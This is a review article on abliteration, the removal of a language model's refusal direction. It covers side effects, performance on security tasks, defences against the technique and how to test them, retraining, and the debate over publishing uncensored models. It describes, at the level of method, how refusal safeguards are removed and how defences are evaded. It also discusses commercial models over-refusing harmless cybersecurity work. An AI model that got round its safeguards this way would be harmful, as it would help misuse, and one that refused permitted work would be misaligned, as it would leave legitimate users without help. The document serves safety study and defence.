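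### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA tests models on questions that have a popular but false answer, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Abliteration seems to lower scores on it more than on other general tests. When Wuhrmann and colleagues abliterated Llama 3.3 70B, its scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and a test of instruction following moved by at most one point, but its TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1. Abliteration did little harm to the court work they were studying. Three automatic judges rated the model's translations at most 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale, and the share of summaries that toned down the source text fell from 12.3% to 3.7%.

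An independent tester found the same pattern in an abliterated version of Qwen3.5 27B that people had downloaded more than 200,000 times. It scored 83.8% on MMLU, compared with 84.4% for the original, but lost five to seven points on TruthfulQA. The publisher had called the edit a crude proof of concept. The edit used a direction from one layer, chosen by a rule of thumb, with no check on whether that was a good choice.

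The tester guessed that this carelessness explained about three quarters of the loss. To check, the tester made a second version, following Arditi and colleagues' procedure more closely by comparing many candidate directions and rejecting any that noticeably changed replies to harmless requests.

| Test | Original | Published edit | Careful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, choosing the one true answer | 40.3% | 34.5% | 35.3% |
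| TruthfulQA, probability given to all true answers | 58.4% | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| Refusals of 39 harmful requests | 35 | 7 | 0 |

On the second measure, careful editing recovered 0.9 of the 7.0 points lost, which could be noise. The carefully edited model also refused less than the published one, so leaving more refusal in place doesn't explain its slightly higher score. Most of the loss in this model therefore seems to come from removing the refusal direction at all. A different kind of edit might lower the score less, such as one that spares the part of the direction that overlaps with harmless requests.

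The tester suggested that questions about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and false cures are close to subjects on which models learn to be cautious, so removing that caution also makes them more likely to favor false answers. The edit might instead make models more agreeable, and so more inclined towards popular beliefs. The results fit both explanations. Both scores depend on the probabilities a model gives to listed answers, so they don't measure how often it would state a falsehood in its own words.

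### Stock-market decisions

A model can keep its test scores and still become more inclined towards certain judgements. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for this change in a task that gave the models nothing to refuse. Each model played a fund's research director. It read analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate about a stock, then predicted whether the stock would rise or fall over the following weeks, stated its confidence, and wrote one sentence arguing against its own decision.

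Fafuła compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with abliterated versions made by the same publisher. The four models each made five predictions per stock per week for 60 Warsaw stocks over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600. The original and edited models received identical prompts, and none refused.

| Change after abliteration | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that the stock would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
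| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the sentence against its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of that sentence | 3.7 → 2.7 | 3.5 → 1.3 |

The stock market's rise during most of the period can't explain the edited models' extra optimism, because the original models were given the same evidence. The edited models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. They weren't better at investing, and none of the four models beat simply holding the stocks. General damage to the models is also an unlikely explanation, since the edited Qwen followed the required format as well as the original did.

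Fafuła gives two reasons to reject the idea that abliteration only revealed optimism the original models already had. The original models answered all 10,800 of their prompts, so no predictions were missing because of refusals. And if the edit had simply removed inhibitions, it should have made both models more confident, but it made Qwen more confident and Gemma less.

The first reason counts strongly against the idea that refusals had blocked an opinion. It counts less against a broader version of the idea, because safety training might also make a model's answers more cautious without making it refuse, and the edit could undo that too. The second reason depends on a small change in Gemma. Its average confidence fell by less than 0.01, although the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.6 or lower rose from 16% to 30%. Fafuła had planned to use a cutoff of 0.45, which almost no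 predictions fell below, and chose 0.6 after seeing the data. Only the increase in optimism confirmed a prediction Fafuła had registered in advance.

An abliterated model can make different decisions from its original in work that has nothing to do with refusal. It is unclear how far this extends. Fafuła tested one task, in Polish, using one publisher's edits, and notes that the models may have become more positive in general, not just about stocks. Fafuła also did not compare them with models edited along a random direction, so any edit of that size might cause some of the shift.

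Fafuła also found that differences in packaging can look like effects of abliteration. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła discarded that model's first predictions and collected them again with the correct template. An earlier pilot compared models that had been compressed in different ways, and abliteration wrongly appeared to remove low-confidence answers.

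### Willingness and competence in security work

People who defend software often want fewer refusals, because their requests can sound like an attacker's. But removing refusals doesn't necessarily make a model good at handling those requests. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) abliterated three sizes of a programming model to produce examples of flawed code, which could be used to train programs that detect such flaws. Afterwards the models hardly ever refused, but the smallest still failed at the task much more often than the larger ones.

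*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful abliterated models are for defensive work. It compared Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B with public abliterated versions of each. The tasks were to judge whether code is vulnerable, name the type of weakness, find the vulnerable line and, for Gemma only, write a patch. The table combines results from prompts worded as ordinary code review and prompts that mentioned authorisation or used security terms.

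| Task | Gemma, original | Gemma, abliterated | Qwen, original | Qwen, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether code is vulnerable | 58.4% | 57.2% | 55.7% | 56.8% |
| Correct type of weakness | 19.3% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| First choice is a vulnerable line | 9.0% | 10.1% | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| Java patch in a usable form | 29.9% | 67.8% | – | – |
| Java patch compiles | 9.0% | 32.8% | – | – |
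| Java patch passes every test | 1.1% | 3.4% | – | – |

Neither version refused often on the first three tasks, so the small differences there must come mostly from the quality of the answers. The gap is much larger for patches, where the abliterated Gemma produced 58 that compiled and the original produced 16. But this doesn't show that the abliterated version was better at repairing code, because similar proportions of the compiled patches passed every test (6 of 58 for the abliterated version and 2 of 16 for the original).

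Most of the gap came from the wording of the prompts. The original model gave usable patches for 32 of 59 Java vulnerabilities when the prompts read like ordinary code review. The count fell to 13 when the prompt described an authorised security review and to 8 when it used security terms, while the abliterated version kept producing patches. With neutral wording, the original completely fixed slightly more vulnerabilities than the abliterated version in Java (2 against 1), Python (6 against 5) and C or C++ (7 against 4). These counts are tiny, but they don't suggest that abliteration improved the model's underlying skill.

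In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) measured unsafe compliance, which Li and colleagues did not. Unsafe compliance means helping with requests outside legitimate work. They tested three small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) on 30 authorised security tasks, 20 ordinary tasks and 10 misuse requests. They removed refusal directions while the models ran, without saving the change to the weights, and also fine-tuned copies with LoRA. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and lower is better for unsafe compliance.

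| Version | Security tasks | Ordinary tasks | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| One direction removed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four directions removed | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned to suppress refusal | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned to suppress refusal and on ordinary tasks | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
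| Fine-tuned on ordinary tasks only | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

Removing one direction barely improved the models' performance on security work but made them far more likely to help with misuse. The unsafe scores are based on only ten requests per model, so a score of 0.10 means 3 replies out of 30 and 0.47 means 14. The difference between those two scores is probably real, but smaller differences may be due to chance.

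Fine-tuning nearly doubled the security score, and most of that gain must have come from greater competence rather than fewer refusals. The original models refused 17% of the security tasks. Even if they had answered those tasks perfectly, their score would have risen only from 0.46 to 0.63. The training data included 240 security examples, from which the models could learn what a good answer looks like.

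Refusal explains even less of the difference between altered and original models when they work as agents, reading files and running commands over many steps. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested four models and uncensored or abliterated versions of them on 30 contained security tasks. The altered Gemma 4 31B completed 14.0% of its runs and the original 0.7%, although neither ever refused. The altered Gemma models also did better on ordinary programming tasks, so the advantage wasn't specific to security. An abliterated Qwen model did worse than its original (2.0% against 5.3%), and an abliterated Llama couldn't use the tools properly.

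Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, tested original and abliterated versions of newer models from DeepSeek and Z.ai on two sets of known software vulnerabilities. In three of their four main comparisons, the two versions performed about equally well. In the fourth, the abliterated GLM-5.3 Flash solved 36 of 120 tasks and the original solved 22. But when the same tasks were run through other hosting services with different testing software, the original solved 69 and the abliterated version 56. An automated check found no refusals in excerpts from the original models' runs, though the excerpts omitted much of the text. The researchers therefore couldn't attribute the abliterated GLM's extra successes to the removal of refusal.

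### Whether fine-tuned models pay a similar price

Fine-tuning a model to remove refusal has no consistent effect on its general abilities. It left them intact in Lermen and colleagues' experiment, but affected them more than weight editing did in experiments by Halloran and by Kabir and Tiganj. In the small models David and Gervais tested, it raised the score on ordinary tasks.

There is much less evidence about the subtler changes. Fafuła tested no fine-tuned models, and the TruthfulQA losses described above all come from abliteration. If removing refusal causes the shift towards optimism and popular misconceptions, a fine-tuned model might show it too. It might also shift differently if its training answers have their own slant. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to fine-tune and abliterate copies of the same model until they refuse about equally often, then give them the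 same questions and decisions. The researcher would also need to vary the fine-tuning data, since one set of answers could produce a shift that another would not.

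## Whether refusal can be made harder to remove

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop people from editing them, so any defence has to be in the weights before release. Researchers have tried to change how a model words its refusals, what the refusals depend on, how easy the refusal direction is to find, when in training the model learns about safety, and how it responds to later fine-tuning. In tests by their developers, some of these defences preserve most refusals after ordinary abliteration, but retests by other researchers have been less encouraging.

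### Longer refusals

Standard refusals are short and similar. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this is why one direction can control them. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines the request, and then explains the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three chat models on these "extended refusals" and 5,711 ordinary instructions, then measured the refusal direction again in each trained model and edited the weights to remove it.

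The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions each model refused, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU, before and after the edit.

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, extended training | MMLU, original | MMLU, extended training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 47.5% → 46.8% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 65.6% → 64.0% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
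| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 60.9% → 59.6% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

The training lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. Abliterating a trained model then did more damage than abliterating an original, and left up to 11% of its replies incoherent. The abliterated model is therefore somewhat worse but still refuses most harmful requests. The refusal figures may be a little high because the judge only labelled replies safe or unsafe, so a reply that gave the neutral overview and never declined could count as a refusal.

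Abu Shairah and colleagues think the longer answers spread refusal over more of the model's activations. As evidence, they report that the edit brought the average activations for harmful and harmless requests 38% closer together in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 13% closer in the trained version. Llama 2 fits this explanation less well. After the edit, the trained Llama refused far more often than the original even though its two averages were closer together (61.0 versus 83.3), so the distance between the averages can't be the whole reason refusal survived.

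### Training with the direction suppressed

A more direct approach is to train the model to refuse while its usual refusal direction is unavailable. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, call their version DeepRefusal. They find the refusal direction in the ordinary way, then remove it from the model's activations at randomly chosen layers and tokens while fine-tuning the model on refusals. In some examples, they also start the reply with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The model has to learn to refuse anyway, so its refusals can't depend on that one direction or on the first words of its reply.

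The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered after the researchers removed its refusal direction. Before removal, none of these models answered more than 4.2%.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The models in the middle column are a useful control because they were trained on the same examples without the suppression. Extra refusal training alone helped only a little, so it is less likely to explain the extended-refusal results, which lacked such a control.

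This kind of training partly failed on Llama 2. When Xie and colleagues removed the original model's refusal direction from the trained model, it answered none of the harmful requests. When they instead removed a refusal direction measured in the trained model, it answered 36.9%. The training had apparently moved some of the refusal to a new direction instead of spreading it out. Young cites a similar result for another 7-billion-parameter model, where adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional.

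DeepRefusal left Llama 3's MMLU score almost unchanged and lowered its score on GSM8K's math problems from 75.4% to 72.4%. Its conversation quality fell more, from 6.9 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale. The results also depended heavily on how often the researchers removed the refusal direction during training. With a removal probability of 0.3, the model still answered 73.5% of harmful requests after the edit. A probability of 0.5 nearly eliminated these answers, but the model refused 28.5% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. At a probability of 1, it refused 49.5% of them.

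*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea over several rounds. Each round suppresses all the refusal directions found so far and trains the model to refuse without them, which should leave it with several independent ways to refuse.

### Hiding the direction

Abliteration needs an estimate of the refusal direction, so a developer can also try to make that estimate wrong. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, does this by editing weights, without training. Where a layer would normally write a vector along the refusal direction to the residual stream, the edited layer writes a small random vector, an "alias", instead. Truong then corrects the matrices in later layers that read from the stream, so that they respond to the alias roughly as they did to the original vector. The model should refuse as before, but comparing average activations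 no longer gives a clear refusal direction.

Truong reports refusal as a score, not a percentage, with higher values meaning more refusal. In Llama 3 8B, ordinary abliteration lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defence and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. The defence helped Gemma more, but it also lowered Gemma's GSM8K score from 56.2% to 33.6% and its MMLU score from 74.1% to 69.3%, while Llama lost less than two points on each test. Truong points out that the method is useless if the unprotected weights are already public, since anyone can edit those. The same is true of every other defence added to a finished model.

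*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a related method, which leaves the real refusal signal alone and adds decoy parameters to the weights to create a stronger false one, so that someone who measures the refusal direction finds and removes the decoy instead. According to Young, the method cut the success rate of one automated abliteration tool on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the signal itself. For each layer, they measure how well the refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones:

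$$d = \frac{(\text{average harmful score} - \text{average harmless score})^2}{\text{variance of harmful scores} + \text{variance of harmless scores}}.$$

In the toy model, harmful requests averaged 5.6 along the refusal direction and harmless ones 0.6. If both groups have a variance of 1, $d$ is 25/2 = 12.5. If training brought the averages to 3.6 and 2.6, $d$ would fall to 0.5, and the difference between the averages would be a poor guide to refusal. INSEP trains a small set of added weights to reduce $d$, concentrating on the requests that are still easiest to separate. At the same time, it trains the model to keep its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. The model then has to base its refusals on something that remains after the direction is removed.

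After ordinary abliteration, Qwen2.5 7B had an average harm score of 0.80 out of 1 without INSEP and 0.05 with it. INSEP did not change the model's MMLU score, but it raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.1% to 6.4%. Brugere and colleagues say the method makes abliteration harder but still possible. Most of the edits they tested used example prompts that overlapped with INSEP's training data.

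### Teaching safety during pretraining

Chat models normally learn most of their refusals after pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that starts earlier, by changing the pretraining text. The developers score this text for safety, rewrite unsafe passages, add refusals and moral education, and tag harmful material. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) explains that the rewritten passages describe why a behaviour is unsafe and when people may discuss it in general terms. The most harmful passages become pairs of requests and refusals. In that study, chat models were safest in ordinary use when this material first appeared midway through pretraining.

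Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether the recipe protects refusal from abliteration. They used published versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, that differ only in which parts of the recipe they include. They gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, with and without an edit that removed a refusal direction while the model ran. Before the edit, the version with rewritten text but no tags or refusals refused harmful requests most often, but it lost many of those refusals after the edit. Versions that also had tags or refusals lost fewer. The version with the full recipe lost the fewest and still refused most of the harmful requests.

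This suggests that a mixture of safety data gives a model more than one basis for refusing. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the edit itself may have been weak. It removed no refusals from a Qwen3 model, while Halloran's edit removed most refusals from Qwen3 4B. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested the recipe on only one small model and did not measure general ability.

Safety pretraining has not reliably protected models from fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from the original safety pretraining project and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered text.

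### Resisting later fine-tuning

A defence against abliteration is of limited use if fine-tuning can cheaply remove refusal instead. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Brugere and colleagues included fine-tuning in their tests.

The best-known attempt to make refusal harder to remove is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive. The paper described TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks it considered.

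In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) retested TAR and other defences. They altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways and searched for the most damaging settings for each. They counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their score on a harder version of MMLU, because a model that has lost its abilities is less dangerous even if it never refuses. Each model's highest harm score was above 0.74 out of 1, whether or not it had a defence.

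For Llama 3 8B, TAR lowered that worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any tampering, the TAR version scored only about 18% on the ability test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of this loss came from wrong answers, though some came from failing to answer in the required format. When Hossain and colleagues trained their own TAR versions of three models, the average harm score after deliberate tampering fell from 0.85 to 0.79 for one and did not improve for the other two.

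The defences did better against a short fine-tuning run with little harmful data. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3 8B's harm score after such a run from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength run, the score was at least 0.82 on all three models tested, with either Booster or TAR. Such defences may therefore be more useful against light or accidental damage than against someone determined to remove refusal.

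### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

These defences all try to keep the model refusing. A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because abliteration can't add knowledge the model never learned, as FailSpy's experience with Phi-3 suggested.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how durable such ignorance is. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that contained several terms associated with dangerous biology. The filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and took less than 1% as much computing power as training. The models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, but the researchers found no loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

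The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, more than ten times what models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, but they expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get. The fairly harmless collection they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000.

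Filtering training data has limits that refusal does not. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, for example after a search tool retrieves it. It will also be less useful to scientists with legitimate questions about the missing subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Insulting someone or writing a fraudulent email requires no such knowledge, so filtering would do little to prevent either once refusal is removed. The researchers did not turn their models into chat assistants, so the models had no trained refusals to remove. It is reasonable to infer that filtering would limit the harm from an abliterated chat model, but they did not test this directly.

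### What a fair test would include

According to Young's review, several defences protect much less well against methods their developers did not test. Hossain and colleagues cite a similar pattern for fine-tuning, where developers often report that a defence resists thousands of training steps, but outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

A fair test therefore has to give the attacker realistic freedom. Testers should measure the refusal direction again in the defended model, since DeepRefusal would have looked perfect on Llama 2 if it had been tested only with the original model's direction. They should try several kinds of editing and fine-tuning, with settings tuned to each model, and report the worst result as well as the average. The test requests should not overlap with the defence's training data. To find out whether a defence's distinctive component matters, testers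 should also compare the defended model with one given the same amount of ordinary refusal training.

Tests of a defence should cover several models and repeated runs. Young reports that ReFAT, an early defence that trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction, cut the success of abliteration on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. When Brugere and colleagues used ReFAT on Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the harm score after ordinary abliteration only from 0.80 to 0.73. Because chance affects both training and editing, they trained each defence three times and repeated most types of edit three times on each trained model.

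A test also has to distinguish refusal from damage, because a model that produces nonsense gives no harmful answers. Brugere and colleagues combine their measurements, each from 0 to 1, as

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{original MMLU}}\right).$$

Directness is the share of replies that address the question. Because the formula takes the lowest of the three quality measures, a defence can't make up for incoherent replies by refusing few harmless requests. One defence reduced Llama 3.2 1B's harm score to 0.003, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests. The defended model scored 0.09 overall, compared with 0.38 for the undefended model. With Truong's aliases, Gemma 2 2B had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question.

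Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this combined score averaged 0.47 with no defence, 0.80 with INSEP, and between 0.38 and 0.56 with each of six older defences. Each older defence did worse than no defence on at least one model. The comparison may favour INSEP, since its developers chose the score and ran the older defences with their published settings. They tuned older defences on only one model, where most of those tuned improved but none caught up with INSEP.

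### Whether retraining restores refusal

People often train downloaded models further. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects an already abliterated model. They edited the weights of five chat models to suppress refusal, then trained one copy of each with supervised fine-tuning on general instructions and another with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each version refused.

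| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored more than two thirds of the lost refusal on average, although only about 0.1% of its examples contained a refusal. RLHF restored almost none, but its data included harmful prompts without written refusals to imitate, so the training signal towards refusing was much weaker. The result therefore doesn't show that RLHF in general preserves the edit.

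One might expect the fine-tuning to have put back what the edit removed. To check, Glass and colleagues compared the change $E$ that the edit made to the weights with the change $U$ that the later training made:

$$\text{share of the edit reversed} = -\frac{\langle U, E \rangle}{\lVert E \rVert^2}.$$

Here $\langle U, E \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert E \rVert^2$ is the same sum for $E$ with itself. If training exactly undid the edit, the result would be 1. In 20 runs, half of which tested a different edit that shortened replies, the result never exceeded 0.0079. The models had started refusing again with more than 99% of the edit still in place.

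Refusal can therefore return even though the edit to the weights is close to permanent. Glass and colleagues did not find out how it returned. Since abliterated models can still recognise harmful requests, a few examples may be enough to connect that recognition to refusal by another route. The researchers suspect that repeating the original edit might not remove the restored refusals in that case, but they did not test this.

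The content of the new data probably matters more than the retraining itself. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data made unedited models refuse less, while in this experiment instruction data with a few refusals made edited models refuse more. Anyone who fine-tunes an abliterated model has to measure its refusals again, because finding the edit in the weights won't show whether it still works.

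## Reasons for removing refusals and objections to distributing the models

People who remove refusals mostly defend modifying their own copy of a model, while critics mostly object to publishing the modified models. The dispute has practical consequences because thousands of these models are already on public websites.

### How many models there are

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions included words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "jailbreak". The search found 8,608 repositories, each a page with its own set of model files. They had been downloaded about 43 million times in total by September 2025. The top 5% of publishers accounted for more than 60% of the downloads.

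Neither total is a count of distinct models or of people. Several repositories can contain the same model in different formats, and more than half of those found used GGUF, a file format suited to ordinary computers. The search also included the term "roleplay", which describes a use rather than a change to refusals, and it could not find modified models that were not labeled as such.

Hugging Face counts downloads by repository, not by user. One person who runs a model on newly rented cloud machines may download it again each time, but a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Some repositories also don't display their counts. The total therefore shows that the models circulate widely, but not how many people use them or why.

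Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, reported more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. (Heretic is a program that removes refusals automatically.) Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, found 8,159 models with "abliterated" in their names that September. Sokhansanj's count from the year before was higher than the July figure, but it used many more search terms, so the difference doesn't show a decline. Modified models are a tiny part of Hugging Face. A November scan by Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, covered almost 3.3 million public model repositories, about 400 times Guézennec's figure.

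### Refusals that block harmless work

One reason to remove refusals is that they can get in the way of legitimate work, as happened at Hugging Face. In July 2026, the company disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) recounts that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This failed because the work required sending the models large amounts of real attack data. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

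The incident is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders and that an open-weight model is a useful fallback. It is weaker evidence that defenders need a model with its refusals removed, because GLM-5.2 is Z.ai's own release, not an abliterated copy.

Less urgent complaints are common. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers objected that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026).

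One objection is that developers can reduce these refusals and keep the rest. Kim and Kim did much of this just by deleting stock refusals from the safety examples. Developers can also relax the limits for selected customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws.

Neither option helps someone whose downloaded model refuses a harmless request today. Registration also lets the developer decide who qualifies. Z.ai made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, rather than leaving a few closed-model companies in control of them. But Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, so it was arguing for wider access, not for a model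 that never refuses.

Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Arditi wants something between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions. He suggests studying how users could customise a model without removing all its safeguards. Standard abliteration is poorly suited to this because removing one direction often affects refusals on many subjects.

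### Research that needs compliant models

Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, says most of the demand for modified models comes from legitimate research, according to 何. Download counts can't confirm this because they don't record how people use the models. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward criticizes how freely the models circulate but accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

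Some research requires a compliant model, such as tests of what a model could do for an attacker. Wright (2026) describes in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* how Anthropic researchers abliterated GLM-5.3 for this purpose. The original model refused about 90% of harmful requests on three public tests, and the edited copy refused 2% to 12%. The researchers found no significant loss of ability. In their report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model's weak safeguards substantially help malicious actors, but add that defenders can use the same capabilities.

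Anthropic could make its own edited copy, so the example doesn't show that researchers need public copies. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That is trivial for a large company but could matter to a student or volunteer, and making a copy also takes skill. A group with an edited model could share it privately with other researchers, but it would then have to decide whom to trust, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

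Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. For researchers outside such programmes, a publicly available uncensored model may still be the only practical option.

何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of modified models do not justify the risks. Weighing the benefits against the risks would require knowing how many people use the models for research, how many use them to cause harm, and what each group would have done without them, and nobody has those figures.

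### Control over one's own software

In 2023, Hartford defended uncensored models partly on the grounds of ownership. He argued that a model running on his own computer should do what he wants, as a toaster or a knife does, and should not decide whether to answer him. Weidmann, who takes a similar view, calls safety training "censorship" and thinks abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine".

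Vonk values local models because no company can take them away, raise their price or quietly change them. Anyone whose work depends on a hosted model has reason to care, since the provider can suddenly change what it refuses.

The comparison with a knife has limits. Owners may use knives and computers for many purposes, but the law restricts what they do to other people. Unlike a knife, a language model can also supply skill that its owner lacks. The property argument is therefore strongest for a private copy used harmlessly. It gives less support to publishing an edited model, because that affects people who never chose to run it.

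Defenders of publication can reply that a right to modify software means little to people who can't do the work themselves. The central objection to publication is that it gives those same people modified models they couldn't have made.

### Copies for people who could not make them

Woodward accepts that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he does not think this justifies mass distribution of copies with the safeguards already removed. He calls such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

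How much a published copy helps an attacker depends on the model. Editing a small model takes minutes on suitable hardware, so a public copy saves a capable attacker very little work, though it still helps someone with no technical background. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and is much harder to edit and run. A ready-made copy saves its users the editing, but they must still own or rent the hardware to run it.

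Tech Against Terrorism emphasises that once a model has been downloaded, no provider can log requests, filter replies or withdraw access. Sceptics argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform what they can do, and that terrorists tend to prefer cheap, simple and adaptable tools. Tech Against Terrorism largely accepts this, but argues that an abliterated model fits that description almost perfectly.

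That is more convincing for small models than for the most capable ones. Tech Against Terrorism itself says that Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large to run on home hardware. It considers this a temporary barrier that will disappear once someone offers a modified version as an online service.

Finished copies can also endanger the people who download them. Düzgün found five repositories that contained malicious files and had 2,428 downloads in total. At least four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Two hid a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The malicious files did not result from removing refusals, but people who want a modified model often have to trust an unknown publisher.

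### Weights that nobody can recall

Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories by 29 November 2026, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available through Ollama on that date. Copies that people had already downloaded also remained on their machines. Similarly, when a host removes an abliterated model, this does not remove copies on other hosts or on users' machines.

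Critics of distribution often object that published weights cannot be recalled, which is equally true of the original model. As long as the original weights are public, someone can make a new edited copy after every takedown. Tech Against Terrorism therefore focuses on the first release. It values open weights for privacy, cost and national independence, but wants developers to test whether abliteration removes a model's refusals before they publish it. If no available defence prevents this, the developer would have to judge the release as though the model had no refusals.

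Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. A delay like this gives defenders some time to prepare, but it does not limit the model once the weights are public.

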